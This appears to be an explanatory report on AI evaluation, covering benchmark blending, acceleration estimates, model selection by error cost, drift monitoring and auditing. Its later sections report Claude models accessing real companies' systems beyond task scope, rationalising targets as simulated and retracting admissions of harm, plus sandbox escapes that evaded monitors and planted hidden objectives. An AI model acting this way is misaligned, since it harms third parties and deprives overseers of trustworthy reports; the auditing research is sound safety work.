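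Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged tasks, about 8% of its index, and published a blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted refusals as failures. Fable 5's score on the overall index was almost the same in both, at 75.1% and 74.9%. On GPQA Diamond, however, its score fell from 93.2% to 55.6% without Opus 4.8's answers, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. The older model had therefore supplied about two-fifths of the right answers in the blended GPQA Diamond score.

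Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated its results by whether Fable 5 had completed the task alone. On tasks it completed alone, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. On tasks where Opus 4.8 had stepped in, the rate was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days and the foundation wanted its questions to stay private.

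A blended score is useful to a customer choosing a product, but it doesn't measure how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged questions in both cases. To measure that, an assessor should compare the two models task by task on the questions Fable 5 answered alone, and report how many were left out. The remaining tasks aren't a random sample, because the filters removed mostly science questions. The filters can also change, so an assessor should report the date of a blended score as well as the model snapshot.

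### Are Anthropic's models improving faster?

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The main published measurement compares growth in the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, since October 2025 with its growth before then. The ratio was 1.9, with a 95%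 interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice an analyst could make. With other reasonable methods, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One important choice is when the faster period begins. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites Anthropic's figures from the spring, when the company had just tested a model called Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released about two months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, but this larger figure depends on a gain over just two months.

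Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models understated their ability, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the link between these scores and messier real work is uncertain.

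The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

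Some staff estimated in informal polls that AI was making them 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure little weight. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure is compatible with a doubling of the pace of progress. Capability gains come from both computing power and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor when computing power is fixed, so effective labor has to increase 4 to 9 times to produce that speedup in methods. Cotra raises this to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Each step uses a rough assumption, so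 her result only weakly supports the staff's figure.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. This would also help explain why the ratio falls when METR includes other developers, whose earlier growth was already faster.

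Epoch's public scores show that Anthropic's progress sped up. Its best score rose by about 8 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and by about 20 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. But the scores can't show whether the cause was reasoning training or AI's help with research, since both predict a faster pace over that period. If it was reasoning training, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If it was AI's help with research, and that help grows as the models improve, the rate should keep increasing.

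## How does an assessor choose a model for a job and check it after deployment?

A company that needs a model for one job can use a general capability index to draw up a shortlist, but the top model on the index may not be the best one for that job. To choose, an assessor tests the shortlisted models on the company's own cases and works out what their errors would cost. The testing has to continue after launch, because a model can change while customers are using it.

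### Strengths vary by subject, task and language

The company Mercor uses a benchmark called APEX-1 to test models on tasks from four jobs. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index* listed these leaders in November 2026.

| Job | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate lawyer | Gemini 4 Carbon, 79.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 78.6% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78.5% |
| Management consultant | Gemini 4 Argon, 87.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 86.3% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 84.7% |
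| Primary care doctor | Muse Spark 1.2, 76.2% | Muse Spark Open, 75.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 75.5% |
| Investment banker | Gemini 4 Argon, 83.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 78.5% | Muse Spark 1.1, 75.2% |

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Argon has the best overall score, 81.1% to Carbon's 80.0%. Its 5-point lead in banking gives a bank some reason to prefer it. Argon isn't in the top three for medicine, but its other scores imply a score of about 75.3% there, less than a point behind the leader. With only 100 tasks per job, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so a clinic can't choose between these models from these scores. Mercor also sells training data written by the same network of experts, and a model trained on that data might do better on APEX-1 than on a clinic's own work.

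The differences are larger between less similar kinds of work. On a set of engineering projects that Mercor built with Google, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% and Argon 40.6%, with margins of error below 1.5 points. Each model worked inside a different coding tool, so the scores reflect the tools as well as the models.

Which model does better can also depend on the programming language. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses only Python projects, Mercor found that Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 98.2% to 82.9%. On a similar set covering nine languages, DeepSeek led by 98.2% to 95.5%. Both sets are public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

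Many benchmarks don't help an assessor compare a model's performance across human languages. The first edition of AA-Omniscience had questions only in English, so an insurer couldn't use it to judge how well a model would answer customers in Spanish. It did show differences by subject. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but 7th in science. An assessor can't reproduce these subject rankings from the 600 public questions, which average only 14 per topic.

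### Ability profiles

Scores by subject don't show why a model fails. A question about a medical bill might require medical knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to find one relevant line in a long document, and a model could be weak in any of these.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to separate such demands. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, five fields of knowledge and how unusual the question is. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those agreed by five people.

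Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To stop other demands from interfering, they counted a level 3 logic question, for example, only if it was at level 3 or below on every other scale.

Suppose a model's ability is 2 in logic and 4 in knowledge of insurance. It will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in logic, such as how three exclusions in a policy interact, even if the question needs little knowledge. Giving the model more documents won't help much, but choosing a model with stronger reasoning might.

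Across the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason, even fairly small ones, were better at logic, at picking out relevant information and at understanding what other people believe. A small reasoning model may therefore suit a company that supplies the model with the documents it needs, while a larger one may be better when the model has to recall facts.

The profiles can also predict results on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that they predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models including GPT-4o. High accuracy is easier to reach when models get most questions right, as they often do. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been 84% accurate. The models in the study are also old now, and only about 300 of the questions tested social understanding. A profile can help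 an assessor make a shortlist and explain failures, but the company's own cases are a better basis for the final choice.

### Building a test from real cases

CJR described an attempt to plan such a test for journalism, a Northwestern University project that brought together 23 journalists in the summer of 2025. They identified six uses to test: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarizing, converting content from one form to another, background research and fact-checking. They found it hard to turn these into one benchmark, because newsrooms work differently and much of their material is confidential. CJR advised individual newsrooms to write "fail tests" based on their own editorial priorities. For example, a newsroom might fail any summary that misattributes a quotation, however good the rest is.

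An assessor starts by sampling real cases. A random sample shows how often the model will err in normal use, but it may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of an insurer's claims involve floods, a sample of 400 will have only about 20 of them. The assessor can instead take 100 flood claims and 300 others, then weight the results by each group's share of all claims. Suppose a model gets 10 of the flood claims and 6 of the others wrong. The raw error rate is 4%, but the estimated rate in normal use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.4%.

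The assessor should divide the cases into two sets. The company can use one set to improve its instructions to the model, and the assessor keeps the other private until the final comparison. If the company adjusted its instructions using the cases in that comparison, the scores would be too high.

Experts then write the marking scheme before they see any model's answers, so that a persuasive answer can't influence it. Two of them should separately mark the same few dozen answers. If they often disagree, the scheme is probably too vague.

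The scheme must also state which faults are serious enough to fail an answer outright. APEX-1 reports the average share of criteria that a model meets, which can hide such faults. For example, a set of accounts that meets nine criteria out of ten may still be unusable. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models met most of the criteria but fully completed only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

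Expert time is expensive, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried to do without it in *Self-building benchmarks*. They took job tasks from a US government database, such as computing the tax a client owes. For each task, a model wrote an exam made up of an overview, instructions, made-up data, a submission format, an answer key and a scoring script. If the script gave the answer key less than 99%, the model rewrote both, and after three failures the exam counted as invalid.

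The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% on these exams and were weakest at handling data and financial calculations. The check on the answer key shows only that the key and the script agree. If the same model made the same tax error in both, the exam would pass the check but mark every correct answer wrong. A company using this method should have an accountant work through some of the exams. The method also covered only 149 of the 2,058 core tasks in the occupations studied, because the others needed tools, images or something else that a text-only exam can't provide.

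Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, so the assessor removes the models' names, puts the answers in random order and gives them the same formatting. Artificial Analysis uses blind comparisons between pairs of answers in GDPval-AA, its test of work from 44 occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler cite evidence that models favor text written in their own style, so if a model does the grading, it should come from a different developer than the candidates. The assessor should also run each case several times. Mercor runs each APEX-1 task eight times and averages the results.

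### Choosing by the cost of errors

Suppose the test gives these results for two models that decide whether a claim needs more paperwork.

| | Right | Wrong | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Model B | 80% | 1% | 19% |

Passing a case to a person costs $5, and a wrong answer costs *w*. The average cost per case is

Model A: 0.06*w* + 0.04 × $5 = 0.06*w* + $0.20

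Model B: 0.01*w* + 0.19 × $5 = 0.01*w* + $0.95

The two are equal when 0.05*w* = $0.75, so A is cheaper if a wrong answer costs less than $15 and B is cheaper if it costs more. The company could instead pay staff $5 for every case. If staff made no mistakes, that would be cheaper than B once a wrong answer cost more than $405.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A, per 1,000 cases | Model B, per 1,000 cases | Staff only |
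|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $15 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $3,200 | $1,450 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $30,200 | $5,950 | $5,000 |

Here *w* is the average cost of a wrong answer, and a few expensive errors can account for most of it. If 95% of errors cost $2 to fix but 5% lead to a dispute that costs $1,000, the average is about $52. B is then much cheaper, even though most of A's errors cost only $2. If the two models make different kinds of error, each needs its own *w*.

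The $15 figure is also uncertain. If the results came from 400 cases, the 5-point gap between the models' error rates has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which puts the break-even cost between $10 and $30. A company whose errors cost about $20 each would need a larger test to choose with confidence, but one whose errors cost $200 each should choose B now.

### How a model in use can change

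A developer can release a new snapshot under an existing name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version. Two employees of the same company could therefore have used different models on the same day, both called GPT-5.6 Sol.

In an early study of such changes, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that this method takes thousands of queries and that the versions were publicly identified as different releases. The 2023 study could show that a new release behaved differently from an old one, but not that a developer had changed a model without telling its users.

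The instructions and settings around a model can change too. In the spring of 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that three changes to the product were the cause and that the model itself had not changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users noticed the difference, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. An update on March 26 contained a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning during a session. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.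 On April 16, it added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses, as LeadDev reported. The instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

A fault in the computers that run a model can also change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
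- From August 25, a configuration error on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change to how Claude picks its next word exposed a fault in other software, which sometimes discarded the most likely word. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's own tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers also had trouble finding examples, because privacy rules limited their access to customers' conversations. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The company gave a detailed account and admitted several failures, which makes the account more believable, but outsiders can't check it against the company's logs.

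The effect also depended on where a customer bought access. On Amazon's service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An assessor should therefore test a model through the service the company's customers will use.

### Retesting and alarm limits

The simplest precaution is to pin the snapshot, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. Pinning prevents surprise upgrades, but it would not have prevented the server faults of 2025. The company should also keep dated copies of its instructions and settings, so it can tell its own changes from the developer's.

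The assessor then runs a fixed set of private cases at regular intervals. Quarterly tests, which some AI certificates require, could have missed either of Anthropic's episodes. Customers' questions change, so the assessor should also grade a fresh sample of live cases.

Small increases in the error rate take many cases to detect. To tell a rate of *p*₁ from a rate of *p*₂, each test needs about this many cases:

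*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, which is the significance level. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, which is the power. For a rise from 4% to 6%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

A test of 400 cases would detect that rise only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a jump from 4% to 10% takes only about 280 cases per test.

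Using the same cases each time reduces the number needed, as it does when comparing two models. If 3% of the cases go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 780 cases are enough to detect the rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%.

Frequent testing brings more false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three a year even if the model never changed. Many assessors would therefore set a stricter limit, such as three standard errors above the normal rate. With a normal rate of 4% and 500 fresh cases a week, the alarm goes off at 34 errors, or 6.8%. False alarms then happen roughly once a decade, but a real rise to 6% takes about four weeks to set off the alarm. A cumulative chart, which adds up each week's excess over the normal rate, can detect small, lasting rises sooner.

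The share of cases passed to staff needs no grading, so the company can track it every day on all live cases. A sudden change in that share is a good reason to run the full test early, and so is a notice from the developer. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) at first said only that the developer was investigating a potential issue. A customer with a test ready could have checked its own cases immediately.

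### Is it still the same model?

An assessor can also check a model for changes without grading any answers. Some services show customers the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). These values vary slightly between identical requests, because each request shares a computer with other customers' requests and may run on different hardware.

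Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. They repeat this several times, do the same at a later date, and average the values for each token in each period. Their measure of change is

*S* = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

To test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, they pool the results, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate *S*. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an *S* as large as the original, they conclude at the 5% level that something has changed.

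The method was tested on five small models and 290 altered copies, some with only one extra step of training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions, though that difference could be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

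Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. None was on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download and host. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

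The method requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided. A provider could also recognize the test and send it to an unchanged copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses that problem for downloadable models, which an assessor can run independently for comparison. Its test is designed to detect a cheaper, compressed version even when the provider uses that version for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test of companies that resell access to other developers' models.

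These tests don't show whether a change made the answers better or worse. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found was probably a harmless difference in how the service displayed tokens. After an alarm, the assessor should therefore rerun the company's own cases and recalculate the costs. If Model A now gets 8% wrong instead of 6% and still passes 4% to staff, the break-even cost falls from $15 to about $11. A company whose errors cost $12 each should then switch to Model B.

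## How does an auditor find out what a model did and why?

When a model misleads a customer or damages something it should have left alone, an auditor has to find out what happened, what caused it and whether it would happen again. These questions need different evidence, because a complete record of the model's actions may not show why it took them, and knowing the cause may not show how often the same thing would happen.

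### What counts as evidence

Suppose the home insurer's chatbot wrongly told a customer that the policy covered a stolen bicycle. The auditor needs the log of that conversation, including the customer's words, the insurer's instructions, the passages the search function found, the model snapshot, the settings and the reply. If the model could use tools, the auditor also needs every action it took and every result. Records that the model didn't write, such as an email server's log, are better evidence than the model's summary, because a model can report sending an email that it never sent.

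Suppose the log shows that the search function found last year's policy, which did cover bicycles. The old policy is a likely cause, but the model might have given the same answer without it. To test this, the auditor replays the conversation 100 times with the old policy and 100 times with the current one, changing nothing else. If the model gives the false answer 70 times with the old policy and 4 times with the current one, the old policy raises the chance of the error by 66 percentage points. Something else causes the 4 errors made with the current policy. Replays need the original model snapshot, so the auditor should ask the developer early to keep it available.

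Replays can only test causes that the auditor can change in the conversation. Training records may show where a tendency came from, such as training tasks that rewarded it. In interviews, staff can explain decisions that no log contains, such as why a team released one version instead of another. People misremember and protect themselves, so the auditor checks what they say against dated documents. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes, for signs of something missing from its written output. This activity is hard to interpret and works better as a source of leads than as proof.

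To judge whether the error would happen again, the auditor needs to know how often it occurs, which a single transcript can't show. The auditor replays the same case many times, tries similar ones, and repeats both after the insurer has fixed the database. If 100 replays produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

### Anthropic's investigation of four break-ins

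In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an unusually detailed investigation of its own models. Four Claude models had got into real organizations' systems during exercises whose goal was to break into a practice target and find hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

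Anthropic first had to find every case. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some records, and staff found a fourth case after they began collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious, so a large number of undiscovered cases is unlikely. It could still have missed a case that the filter excluded or that Claude misjudged.

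The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded in its July report that they had attacked real targets by mistake and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

Most of the evidence against the July explanation came from Claude Mythos 5, which had published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly, but it usually didn't during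 the task.

Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that much doubt should have made it more cautious.

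The belief still mattered somewhat. Mythos 5 had gone ahead when it strongly suspected that the system was live, but it never did so by the original route after Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company needed a different explanation. The company's name nearly matched the fictional target's, and the model described the company as real in its reasoning. When Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked the model about its situation, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had permission. Anthropic therefore varied the signs of realism and the signs of permission separately.

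| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 record | Replays in which the model still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading. The percentages are all consistent with 48 replays per row. If there were 48 and they were independent, the 46-point drop after the notice has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is clearly more than chance. The 2-point drop after the business record has a similar margin, so realism could still have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

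These experiments show that an explanation can sound plausible without predicting behavior. The explanation that Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation fitted everything the model wrote, but it also implied that evidence that the system was real would hold the model back, and most such evidence didn't. The explanation that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission implied that a ban would stop the model and that proof that the company was real would not, which is roughly what happened. An auditor should write down what each explanation predicts before running the replays, because almost any result can be made to fit afterward.

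Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", reading evidence in ways that favored carrying on, and "recklessness", pursuing the task even where that could do harm. These terms describe the pattern well but don't explain much about its cause. A more testable idea was that a model carries on partly because it has already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped in replays without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it.

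A third model, used internally for research, shows why a record of what a model did once is a poor guide to what it would do again. It recognized the name of a real company and called off its attack. When Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

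### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also checked whether training had rewarded Mythos 5 for biased reasoning. If it had, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. Instead, a classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late. This is evidence against that explanation, but Anthropic isn't sure how closely the mild forms relate to the incident.

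Another possible cause was something missing from the training. Anthropic had made a few training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't complete them. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, then released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. An investigator could not have learned of this decision from a transcript, and so needs the training records and access to the people who made it.

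To measure the effect, Anthropic compared two ways of continuing to train a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the saved version averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and a copy trained on more tasks of this kind 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behavior, though it found no single root cause.

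It also couldn't settle whether Mythos 5 had in some sense registered that the internet was real. One tool, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences, gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation. But the tool's sentences can be fabricated, and Anthropic treats its results as weak evidence. The whole investigation was also limited because models graded most of the results, Anthropic studied the fourth incident only briefly, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company was also investigating itself, although it published the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access to its records and staff.

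### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

A model can explain its actions in the reasoning it writes as it works or in answers to questions afterward. Training shapes both, and either may not describe the computation behind an action. When an auditor asks a model why it did something an hour ago, the model may just read the transcript and write a plausible explanation, as an outsider would.

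A model's answers also depend on how the auditor asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that nobody would read its note. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Opus 4.7 usually said it had permission, but when asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none. The second answer was correct, but the auditor knows this from the facts of the case rather than from the confession, because a pointed question can also produce a false confession.

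Another investigation found a similar gap between words and actions. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

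Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and an auditor who counted only the mentions would report an improvement either way. Before relying on a model's reasoning, an auditor should ask whether the developer has ever rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote there.

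Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The absence of a plan from a model's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model had no plan.

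A persuasive account can mislead other software as well as people. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a second model that looks for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Human investigators could likewise judge the actions before reading the model's reasons for them.

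An auditor can't rely on a model's actions alone either. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. AISI also tested models in simulated sandboxes, which are enclosures meant to limit what a model can reach. In the weakest one, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting an actions-only monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

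Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems reasonable for deciding which explanations to test. The replays of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were better evidence of cause, because they didn't depend on the models describing themselves correctly.

### Exercises with a planted aim

In a real investigation, nobody can look up the right answer to check the auditor's findings. Researchers therefore train models to have a secret aim or habit and ask investigators to discover it.

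In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted an automated rater would score highly, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the aim investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

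In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a software agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each behavior through either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

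The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model's predictions of what a user would write, with a helper | 53.2% |
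| Chat, plus replies whose opening words a helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They worked because the helper tried many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Some of the tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with the easier models. Such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when a model had learned its behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

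Useful evidence doesn't always lead an auditor to the right explanation. A testing tool's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the investigator took this for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both explanations fitted the summaries, but a sycophantic model should agree with a user's mistakes, while a model that only grows more enthusiastic should do that even when there is nothing to agree with. The "honesty" tool did worse because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed those false leads.

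The results don't show that access to internals is unnecessary. None of the tools let the investigator see the training data, which Marks and colleagues' successful teams could examine. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which teams that could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The success rates may overstate how often real audits would succeed, because a real auditor can't offer ten explanations and count one correct guess as success. They may also understate it, because Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available. In the hardest group of models, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

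If an audit method misses most hidden aims, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and uses a method that finds such aims 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 16%. With a method that succeeds 58% of the time, it should fall to about 10%.

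### Models that suspect a test

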